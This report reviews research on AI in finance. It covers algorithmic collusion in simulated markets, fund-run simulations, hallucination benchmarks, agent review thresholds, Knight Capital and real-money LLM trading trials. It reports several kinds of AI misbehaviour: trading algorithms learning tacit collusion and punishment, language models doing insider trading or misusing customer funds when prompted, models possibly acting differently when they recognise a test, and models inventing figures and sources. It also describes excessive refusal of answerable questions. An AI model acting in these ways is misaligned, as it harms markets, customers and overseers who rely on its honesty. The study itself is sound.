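Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say does not exist. They define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning profits above the competitive level when any one of them could deviate for a short-term gain at the others' expense. They concede that the learning bias might not count as collusion under the definition Calvano and colleagues used in an earlier study of pricing algorithms. The definition matters in court, where intent can be decisive, but it does not change how inaccurate prices are.

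Training time is a more serious problem. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which at one period a second is between eight months and almost 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them. However, the algorithms in the experiment learned together and adapted to each other, whereas two competing funds would train theirs separately. The funds' algorithms might never develop matching habits of restraint and punishment. The learning bias does not require matching habits, since an algorithm can become timid on its own.

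Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied two simulated firms that set product prices with a newer form of reinforcement learning. The firms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations they learned punishments that made undercutting for one period unprofitable. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reviews earlier work that found similar results with several other algorithms that use neural networks. These results weaken the claim that only crude learners collude through punishment, but they do not show that better learners would keep the bias. They also come from product markets, where firms see prices without the random orders of a financial market. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, noted that some Q-learning results did not survive added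 noise, and that more capable learners might find collusion harder.

Dou and colleagues tried between two and nine traders, and the collusion score fell as they added traders beyond the first few. But even a low score can mean a large gain in a larger group, because nine competing traders together earn only 36% of what a nine-trader cartel would, compared with 89% for two. In the model, every informed trader also knows the same true value exactly. Real firms disagree about values, and a firm that sees a rival's large order cannot easily tell whether the rival has stopped colluding or has a different forecast.

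The simulated traders have no compliance desk, but having one might not prevent the collusion. A firm's risk limits and reviews are mostly designed to catch positions that are too large, whereas these algorithms collude by placing orders that are too small. Each order is modest and profitable, which is also why the collusion is a good example of rogue optimisation.

The study is a working paper. As of July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had invited Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit it.

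### Investors who run from a sound fund

The learning bias that makes Dou and colleagues' traders richer can also make investors poorer. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in May 2026, simulates a mutual fund whose investors may leave early. The views are the authors', not the ECB's.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, of whom 30 must decide whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that money, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so every redemption hurts those who stay. If W investors redeem, staying pays

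2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do. When θ is above about 0.77, staying is best whatever the others do. In between, each investor should copy the rest. At θ = 0.7, staying pays 1.40 if nobody else redeems but only 0.92 if the other 29 do.

The researchers filled the 30 places first with Q-learning algorithms, which trained over 500,000 rounds, and then with 30 separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1. Each copy made a single decision after reading a description of the rules. The researchers varied the fund's strength and liquidity, whether it could default, and whether investors knew θ exactly.

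With no default risk and θ known to everyone, both kinds of investor behaved as theory predicts when θ was very low or very high. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above that. Some of the language models redeemed in this range and others stayed.

The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund paid out in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to investors who had stayed. The average payoff was unchanged, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before, and the language models did. The Q-learning investors, however, began to redeem from sound funds. They did so at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better even if everyone else leaves.

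The paper calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. If θ = 0.8 and nobody redeems, staying pays 2 four times in five and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6. In this experiment α is 0.1, so each default cuts the investor's estimate of the payoff from staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1. The chance of such a run is about one in 3,000, but training lasts for 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate has fallen below 1, the investor redeems, and redeeming provides no new information about staying. Only a random experiment could correct the mistake, and random experiments become rare.

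Other versions of the experiment support this explanation. When the researchers raised the payoff in default from 0 to 0.75, without changing the average, the point at which investors stopped redeeming fell by about 20 percentage points. With a lower α, investors took longer to leave a sound fund. When the researchers made redemption risky too, by letting the fund run out of cash, investors kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.95, because those who stayed lost everything in a run while those who redeemed still had a chance of being paid.

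These investors fail at their own objective, so their behaviour is not rogue optimisation. Anyone who compared their returns with those from staying in the fund could see the failure. The investors still harm others, because every needless redemption forces the fund to sell assets at a loss.

The language models split even though all 30 copies received identical instructions and the researchers had set the model to give the least random answers it could. Tiny numerical differences between copies were apparently enough to make some predict that the others would stay, while others predicted a run or planned for the worst. This counts against the fear that identical models will all sell at once. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, echoes that fear when it warns of shared errors. The copies did agree whenever the right answer was clear, but sharing a model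 did not make them act together in the uncertain range, where a run depends on expectations.

When each copy of the language model received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, all the copies reasoned the same way, and each redeemed if its reading fell below a threshold close to the one theory predicts. At θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed because their readings differed. Inaccurate readings made the Q-learning investors redeem more than theory predicts, though usually not all of them at once.

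Anand and colleagues conclude that financial stability depends on the type of AI that investors use. The main weakness of this conclusion is that the language models could read the payoff rules and the probability of default, while the Q-learning investors had to learn them from experience. Part of the difference between the two types may therefore come from knowing the odds, which no investor in a real fund does. A fair comparison would give the language models only a history of payouts, including some unlucky runs.

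When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and money from the instructions, fewer language models redeemed in the middle range. They suggest that financial language may make the model more cautious. A version that described the fund in ordinary prose gave much the same results as the original. These tests make it less likely that the model was just recognising a textbook problem, but they used only one model, which made one decision and had no chance to learn from it.

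### Language models under pressure to break rules

Two older experiments tested whether a language model would break rules for profit. In the insider-trading test that Danielsson cites, first published in 2023, Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-4 the role of a trader under pressure to perform. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy asked various language models to play the chief executive of a financial institution who could misuse customers' assets to repay the company's debts. The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

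The models differed widely in how readily they took the money. The published version, *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2025), reports that they responded to risk aversion, expected profit and regulation in the directions that economic theory predicts, though by differing amounts. But Central Banking's *‘Chat Bankman-Fried’ has poor grasp of governance* reports that the models took more risks when governance structures were in place. In a post about *Chat Bankman-Fried*, the researchers explain that they did not test whether models would lie about what they had done.

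The models in both experiments are now several generations old. The experiments showed that a model could break a rule it had been given, which one clear case is enough to establish, but they cannot show how often a deployed agent would do so. A prompt that supplies a motive, an opportunity and a rule to break, all within a page, looks like a test. A model that recognises this may behave better than it would in deployment, or worse if it treats the exercise as fiction and plays the corrupt executive who seems to fit the story.

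The missing compliance desk matters much more here than in the collusion experiment. A bank can block trades in companies when it has inside information about them, and can require a second person to release customers' assets, so an agent that tried either offence would often fail. The experiments therefore measure an agent's willingness to try, but the harm also depends on controls they leave out.

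Newer tests cover a wider range of misconduct. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) includes market manipulation, bribery and harm to customers' interests. *ReguSim* (2026) tests whether agents follow financial rules that conflict with their incentives. It uses invented records and rules written by the researchers, and cautions that the failures it reports apply to its own tasks and are not evidence of actual misconduct in markets.

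Making the rest of a simulated market more lifelike is also difficult. Researchers could replace random orders with language models that play the ordinary investors. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) compared such models with real investors' records and found that they reproduced some broad patterns of trading but did worse on timing and on which assets people chose. A simple rule based on recent activity remained hard to beat at predicting whether an investor would trade at all.

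### What data from real markets could show

Finding evidence of collusion through punishment would require records that identify who placed each order, which regulators can often obtain but outsiders usually cannot. Researchers would also need price movements unrelated to value, such as those that occur when index funds have to trade because a stock index has changed. If the simulation is right, informed firms will ignore small disturbances, respond to larger ones with a short burst of aggressive trading, and then hold back again.

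People may trade in bursts too, so researchers would also need to know when each firm began using a learning algorithm. The best comparison is between markets where one firm uses such an algorithm and markets where two or more do. An algorithm that merely forecasts better should raise its owner's profits even if no rival uses a learning algorithm. If profits rise and prices become less accurate only after a second firm starts using a learning algorithm, collusion is the more likely explanation.

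A trading firm could test its own algorithm for the learning bias by choosing some order sizes at random and comparing the profits. If larger orders consistently earn more, the algorithm has learned to place orders that are too small. A supervisor could ask to see the results.

Fund runs are hard to study because redemption records do not usually show whether a person or a program made the decision. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that investors use and how firms train them. Researchers could then compare two funds with equally good prospects, one of which has recently been unlucky. If investors that use reinforcement learning leave the unlucky fund at a much higher rate than human investors do, the hot stove effect is real. The same data would show whether accounts that use the same language model leave together or split, as they did in the simulation.

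Firms may already have data on rule-breaking in their logs of orders and transfers that their controls blocked. The useful figure is the number of blocked attempts per thousand decisions, reported alongside the violations that reviewers found only later. Loss reports would miss most of these attempts because a blocked trade causes no loss.

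## Tests of how often models state false financial facts

Hallucination is the easiest of the four failures to count, but the counts are hard to interpret because many tests score both a false answer and "I don't know" as zero. This scoring may also be one reason language models state falsehoods.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They explain such errors in two parts, one for each stage of training.

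In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. Suppose a tester takes an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and counts a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The misclassification rate is the share of statements that this method sorts wrongly. They prove that

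rate of false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to a question and E is the number of possible wrong ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"), so V/E is only about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining reduces it towards zero. So if this method misclassifies 10% of statements, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be false.

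Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model has to guess it unless the date appeared in its training text. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of false output after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on a statistical estimate by Alan Turing. When many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has to guess those.

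Many financial facts rarely appear in print. Thousands of articles give Apple's annual revenue, but a small manufacturer's lease payments for 2017 may appear in a single filing. The theorem does not apply exactly, because such figures follow patterns. Lease payments, for instance, usually resemble the previous year's. These patterns make a model's guess more plausible, but a figure that is 3% out is still wrong, and a reader is less likely to notice it than one that is ten times too large.

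The theory also has a limited notion of truth. It builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from. By that standard, a tax rate remains a fact after the government changes it. Financial facts go out of date constantly, so the theory leaves out a common source of error.

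None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that used a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The second part of their explanation for why models don't behave more like this is that the tests developers use reward guessing. After pretraining, developers adjust a model to make it more useful and accurate, and they judge their progress by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score an average of 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Their argument is based on these incentives, and they did not train a model under different marking to see whether it would guess less.

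Their proposed remedy is to tell the model, in the question itself, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point by answering, and one that is 80% sure expects to lose a whole point.

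A firm can use the same formula in reverse to decide how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct figure saves £10 of an analyst's time and an incorrect one costs £990 on average, the penalty is 99 and t is 0.99. The £990 is hard to estimate because it depends largely on whether anyone catches the mistake.

### Different errors need different remedies

Take an invented company whose annual report gives revenue of £380m for 2024 and £412m for 2025, with an operating profit of £37m in 2025. A model could go wrong about it in several ways:

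| Error | What the model writes | What helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | 2025 revenue was £431m | Looking up the report | The search finds nothing and the model guesses |
| Wrong period or company | 2025 revenue was £380m | Looking up the report, in part | Both years stand side by side in the same table |
| Arithmetic slip | The operating margin was 9.9% (it was 9.0%) | A calculator | The model enters the wrong figures |
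| False citation | The right revenue, with a page that does not give it | Software that opens the page and searches for the figure | The page has the number but does not support the claim |
| Forecast beyond the data | 2026 revenue will be £447m | A stated range and assumptions | Nobody can check it until 2027 |

A figure from the wrong period is particularly hard to catch, because a reviewer who searches the company's report for the number will find it. False comparisons and trends are also hard to catch. A claim that one retailer's margins are improving faster than another's, for example, may take eight separate figures to refute. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on American company filings, counts false comparisons and trends separately from invented numbers.

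The usual remedy for invented figures is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The best evidence on how much such tools help comes from *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026), a test of 220 investment research questions. Former analysts and bankers wrote 11,543 criteria for good answers, about 52 per question. Three language models judge which criteria each answer meets, and the score is the average share met.

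Zhang and colleagues tested some models with only web search, then with six tools, including a database of company filings and a calculator. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 33.0% to 45.0%, and GPT-5.5's from 20.7% to 43.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve (30.7% and 30.5%), although it made as many tool calls as Opus 4.8. These gains do not measure how many falsehoods the tools prevented, because an answer can also miss a criterion by leaving something out.

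Retrieval does not stop a model from guessing when the documents contain no answer. *Beyond Top-K* (2026), a small test of retrieval methods, included five questions that the document could not answer. With a common method, which picks out passages similar in meaning to the question, the model answered four of them. With another method, the model answered none of the five, but it also declined eight questions that the document did answer.

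Retrieval can also introduce errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may repeat false information from a document someone gave it. The treasury agent in the first section's invented example did this when it read a genuine credit agreement that an amendment had replaced.

Models with good search tools still invent sources. Zhang and colleagues found that about 27% of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on websites that had not come up in its searches. These attempts failed more often than others, either because the model had made up the address or because the site blocked it. The model receives an error message when an attempt fails during research, but a made-up address in a finished report causes no error until a reader clicks on it.

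Another possible remedy is a second model that checks the first one's answers against the source. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that on PHANTOM, a benchmark that uses American filings, detection got worse as the documents got longer. That is a serious weakness in finance, where documents are long. The filings in one well-known test average 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026). Training a small model on similar examples improved detection substantially, so the weakness may be partly fixable.

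### Scores from 2023 to 2026

*FinanceBench*, by Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023), is a well-known test with 10,231 questions about listed companies. They meant the questions to be straightforward enough to serve as a minimum standard. They tried 16 combinations of model and set-up on a sample of 150 questions and checked all 2,400 answers by hand. In the best-known result, which Patronus AI, the company behind the test, still gives on its website, GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of the time.

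This figure is now only of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues report that recent models have largely mastered simple extraction of this kind, though they suspect that some models have memorised the answers. When they ranked questions from several tests by difficulty, every *FinanceBench* question ranked as easy. The 81% also counts refusals as well as false answers, so it was not a hallucination rate even in 2023.

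Later tests are closer to an analyst's job. For *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), people with experience at banks and hedge funds wrote 537 questions, and a second expert checked each one. Most questions required several documents, mainly from 2024 onwards so that models could not rely on memory. The best model as of May 2026 was Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 64.37% according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026).

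Vals AI, the company that runs the test, then made it harder. Its *Finance Agent* (2026) reports that the same Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 51.51% on version 2. This version has 450 private test questions and stricter limits on rounding. Each question has several weighted checks, and an answer that fails any check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero. Models have six tools and two hours per question.

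At the end of October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score of 81 models, 65.40%. GPT-6 Astra was 34th with 53.54%, so a strong general model is not necessarily the best at this work. The average also conceals large differences between tasks:

| Kind of question | Best score by any model |
|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | 84.8% |
| Calculations from reported figures | 81.8% |
| Disclosure analysis | 74.5% |
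| Comparing the valuations of similar companies | 52.0% |
| Prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Building financial models | 34.5% |

Models do well when the answer is in a filing or takes one calculation to work out, but much worse when they have to reconcile several documents or carry exact figures through many steps. Vals AI also reports how often a model passes every check on a question. Its page gives two different figures for the best model, 50.88% and 55.79%. By either figure, more than four in ten of that model's answers have something wrong or missing.

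Results on *FrontierFinance* are similar. The best publicly available model, Claude Fable 5, met 49.2% of the criteria. A system built by Samaya AI, which created the test, scored highest at 56.0%. That result deserves some suspicion because the company designed the test itself, although it has published the questions and marking software so that others can check. Even the best systems met only 33% of the criteria when asked to search the market for companies that fit a description.

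An answer can lose marks for an omission or for rounding too loosely, so these scores do not show that a third or a half of what the models write is false. In one of Vals AI's examples, a small model valued a company with figures close to the right ones and still got zero on most of the checks. A blank answer would also have scored zero, so the test rewards guessing in the way that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

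### Wrong answers and refusals

Suppose two invented systems each face the same 1,000 questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 950 | 693 |
| Wrong | 50 | 7 |
| Refused | 0 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 69.3% |
| Points, with a 9-point penalty for wrong answers | 500 | 630 |

B is the better choice if a wrong answer costs more than about six times what a right one is worth, as it often will in finance. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would still put A well ahead.

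Real models differ in this way too. *K-FinHallu* (2026) tested models on questions about Korean finance that they had to answer from retrieved documents. GPT-4o made 214 errors, of which 186 were refusals to answer questions it should have answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 68, of which 44 were answers to questions it should have declined. Both models are now old, but total error counts can still hide this kind of difference. A bank that knew only the two totals would choose Gemini, and might not expect it to answer when it should decline.

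A low hallucination rate can also result from excessive caution. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites an earlier general-knowledge test in which Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but refused 56.77% of the questions it could have answered. Staff who meet that many refusals will probably go back to looking up answers themselves or switch to a less cautious model.

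The number of errors a test reports can depend heavily on how it defines an error. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a company's business data, and reports that it gave no "silent wrong answers" in 80 tasks, compared with four from a larger model. This counts only wrong numbers given in reply to answerable questions. The system also answered nine questions that had no answer, and 12 of 16 ambiguous ones without first establishing what the user meant. Answering an ambiguous question this way can also give the user a wrong number, for example when a manager asks for "sales last quarter", meaning invoices, and receives orders.

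### Chatbots that give money advice

Unlike professional analysts, members of the public who ask a chatbot about their savings usually have no colleagues to check the answers. In November 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? published a test of six AI tools and reported that 17% of people it surveyed relied on AI for financial advice. According to Business Companion (2025), Which? researchers asked each tool 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights, and experts marked the answers. TechRound reports that scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%.

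One question contained a deliberate mistake to test whether the tools would challenge a false premise, which a human adviser would probably do without thinking. It asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, when the allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake. Laughlin adds in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT gave confident advice that could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules.

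In another test, in 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 common questions about personal finance. It scored their accuracy from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The tools did best on simple matters such as how to pay off debt. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT recommended a product that does not exist. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. ChatGPT and Gemini applied American rules to a question about travel insurance because the question had not mentioned Britain.

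Google fairly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said it got different results with ChatGPT's web search switched on. Experts rated each answer out of 20, so a score of 58% does not mean that 42% of the answers were false. Perplexity came top in one test and joint last in the other, on different questions, which suggests that the rankings are unreliable. The individual errors are better evidence, because an invented savings account is a hallucination whatever the sample size, and the questions were ones that many savers might ask.

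### When a low error rate is still too high

Suppose a model gets only one figure in 200 wrong, an error rate of 0.5%, and a quarterly report contains 200 figures. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is correct is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so there is a 63% chance of at least one mistake. To bring that down to 5%, the model could get no more than about one figure in 3,900 wrong.

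Errors may not be independent. If the model takes its figures from five tables of 40, and its only mistake is to read a whole table from the wrong year 0.5% of the time, about 2.5% of reports contain an error, and each of those has at least 40 wrong figures. The average is one wrong figure per report, the same as if each figure had an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer is much more likely to notice 40 mistakes than one.

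Current benchmarks are far too small to measure rates this low. To be 95% confident that a model gets fewer than one figure in 3,900 wrong, a tester would have to check nearly 12,000 independent figures and find no mistakes. The test set for *Finance Agent* version 2 has 450 questions. A firm that produces thousands of figures a month could run a test that large on its own documents, and would learn more about its risk than from a public leaderboard.

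### How people compare

Human analysts also copy figures from the wrong column and mistype formulas, and nobody expects them to be right 3,899 times out of 3,900. It is therefore more useful to compare AI's error rate with that of people doing the same job, but there is little evidence for this comparison. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyer's guide by a company that sells research software, cites a test, Deep FinResearch Bench, in which professional analysts' reports scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and AI reports scored 2.31. These scores measure the quality of a whole report, so they don't show whether the analysts or the AI made more factual errors.

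Most firms are choosing between an analyst working alone and an analyst who checks a model's draft. Zhang and colleagues cite timings for 27 of the *Finance Agent* questions, on which experts typically took 20 minutes for the easiest quarter and an hour for the hardest. Gemini 4 Argon averages about 16 minutes a question on that test and costs $4.38 a question. An analyst who uses the time saved to check the draft may well be more accurate than either the analyst or the model alone, though reviewers often miss errors. But if the firm uses that time to produce three times as many reports, the number of false figures could rise even if the model makes errors less often than the analyst did.

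All these tests measure how often a model's answers are false, but not what happens afterwards. A colleague might correct a false revenue figure the same afternoon, or an investor might buy shares because of it. Two banks could use the same model, with the same error rate, and have very different losses, because one checks every figure against the accounts before anyone acts on it.

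## Reported losses and trials with real money

Checking every figure before anyone acts on it costs time and money, so a firm has to decide which of an agent's actions a person should review first. A simple rule is to review an action if

chance of error × reviewer's catch rate × loss from the error > cost of the review

The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer notices. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each review costs $5. Reviewing a payment is then worthwhile if an error would cost more than

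$5 / (0.005 × 0.8) = $1,250

and the agent can send smaller payments alone. By this rule, autonomy is premature if a firm lets an agent act alone above the threshold, or if the firm doesn't know its own numbers well enough to say where the threshold is. Finding out takes some work. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, the firm would have to check about 600 independent payments and find no mistakes.

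### Where the rule breaks down

The rule applies to one action at a time and depends on someone having time to review it. A person who needs two minutes per payment can't keep up with an agent that sends a hundred a minute. Unless the payments wait in a queue, the firm has to rely on stopping the agent quickly. If every payment is a $500 mistake, stopping after one minute costs $50,000 and stopping after an hour costs $3m, although each payment is well below $1,250.

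The loss also depends on how much the firm can get back. If a bank recovers 90% of the money it sends to wrong accounts, a $10,000 mistake costs it $1,000, which is below the threshold. The same mistake in cryptocurrency, where the sender usually cannot reverse a transfer, costs the full $10,000. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) distinguishes a trading signal, which can be wrong without moving any assets, from a payment, which immediately changes who owns what. A firm could sensibly let an agent produce signals all day but hold each of its payments for an hour.

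Repeated errors are the most serious problem for the rule. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 payments of $1,000 each. If errors are independent, about 50 payments go wrong and the firm loses $50,000. Reviewing every payment would cost $50,000 and save only $40,000, so the firm is right to follow the rule and skip the review.

Now suppose the only possible error is that the agent misreads the whole list of account numbers, which has a 0.5% chance of happening and would lose the firm $10m. The average loss is still $50,000, but a $10m loss could bankrupt the firm. Reviewing the first payment before releasing the rest would cost $5 and save $40,000 on average. The rule would never require that review, because it applies to one $1,000 payment at a time.

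### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460m through an error that repeated rapidly for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, reconstructed the events in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

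Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using the router's Power Peg function but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted the shares already traded and triggered Power Peg to stop, but did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag (an on-off setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

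From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept trading. The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

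Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2m limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

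The loss averaged about $115 a trade over 4 million trades, so a firm that applied the $1,250 threshold to each trade separately would have let them all through. Knight lost about $10m a minute over the 45 minutes, so an automatic block on new orders once the firm's total exposure passed a set limit would have prevented most of the loss. The SEC found that Knight had no such block.

Although Knight had used the router for years, the case counts as premature autonomy because the firm let new code trade without checking the installation and had no reliable way to stop it. The case is well documented, although Knight settled for $12m without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

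Knight's router was conventional software with no machine learning. It followed its code exactly, and engineers could find the cause by reading that code. The case is therefore not evidence of how often AI systems make mistakes. But it shows that a fast system can turn one small mistake into an enormous loss if the firm cannot stop it, and this applies to any program that can place orders, including an AI agent.

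An AI agent's mistake might be harder to diagnose, because no single line of code contains it and the agent may act differently when engineers try to reproduce it. But language models that trade are still slow. In the best-known public trial, each model made a decision every two or three minutes, so it would have made about 15 to 22 in 45 minutes.

### Language models with real money

That trial is Alpha Arena, run by the American start-up Nof1. In its first season, over 17 days to 3 November 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, with no human intervention. These contracts let a trader bet on the price of a coin without owning it. Each model received the same instructions and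 numerical market data, but no news, and its only goal was to maximise profit.

The models could also use leverage, which means taking positions larger than their stake. In an example that Nof1 published, Claude Sonnet 4.5 held positions worth about $91,000 in an account worth $12,296. A 5% fall in all three of its coins would have cost it 37% of the account.

Two models made money and four lost heavily. Published figures for the losers differ, perhaps because of how each source counted positions that were still open. The returns below come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a republished trade article, and the final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

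| Model | Return (Sina) | Final balance (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $4,126 |

By either count, the six together lost a little under 30% of their $60,000.

Trading costs explain part of this. In Nof1's early test runs, fees had the largest effect on the results because the models kept taking tiny profits that the fees wiped out. Before the season began, Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. Even so, according to Sina, Gemini made 238 trades, while Qwen made 43. At a fee of 0.09% for opening and closing a position, 43 trades of $20,000 each would cost $774, and 238 would cost $4,284, or 43% of the stake, before any gains or losses from price changes.

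The 0.09% fee comes from *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company Hygentra about its own four trading agents. Most of the agents' trades were simulated at live prices, and 18% involved real orders. The busiest agent lost an average of 0.043% on each of its 1,507 trades after fees. Without fees, it would have made about 0.047% per trade.

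Nof1 held a second round in late 2025. According to a Bloomberg story in ThinkAdvisor (2026), eight models traded American technology stocks for two weeks in four separate contests, with $10,000 each per contest. (According to Sina's article, they actually traded tokens that track the shares.) The models had to trade defensively in one contest, could see how their rivals were doing in another, and could use high leverage in a third. They lost about a third of the $320,000, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. The best result came from Grok 4.20, which made 158 trades in the contest where it could see how its rivals were doing. Qwen, the winner of the first season, made 1,418 trades under the same instructions.

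Models have also lost money without leverage, so leverage cannot fully explain such losses. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay out if a given event happens. The models could not borrow or put more than 15% of their account into one market. After 57 days they had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same six lost only 1.1% on average on a rival exchange, Polymarket, where they could search for markets instead of choosing from a fixed list. The researchers take this as a sign that platform design matters a great deal, but the Polymarket trial was also only about half as long.

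A trial in currency markets had less lopsided results. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that ten models, each starting with $100,000, traded for six weeks from April 2026. Returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena's first season. The school describes the trading as live but does not say whether the money was real.

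### Skill or luck

A few weeks of trading cannot show which model is best. Suppose an excellent trader has an expected annual profit equal to the annual standard deviation of that profit, a ratio of 1. Over shorter periods the expected profit shrinks in proportion to time, but the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of time. For 17 days the ratio is therefore

√(17/365) ≈ 0.22

If profits follow a normal distribution, this trader has a 59% chance of being ahead after 17 days, compared with 50% for a trader with no skill and no costs. After 57 days the excellent trader's chance is still only 65%. The expected profit would take about four years to reach two standard deviations, a common standard for ruling out luck.

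Qwen's winning margin in the first season is about what luck would produce. By Sina's figures, the six returns had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. The best of six equally skilled traders would on average finish about 44 points above the group's mean, and Qwen finished 50 points above it. Nof1 acknowledges the limited statistical power and saw the rankings change between test runs.

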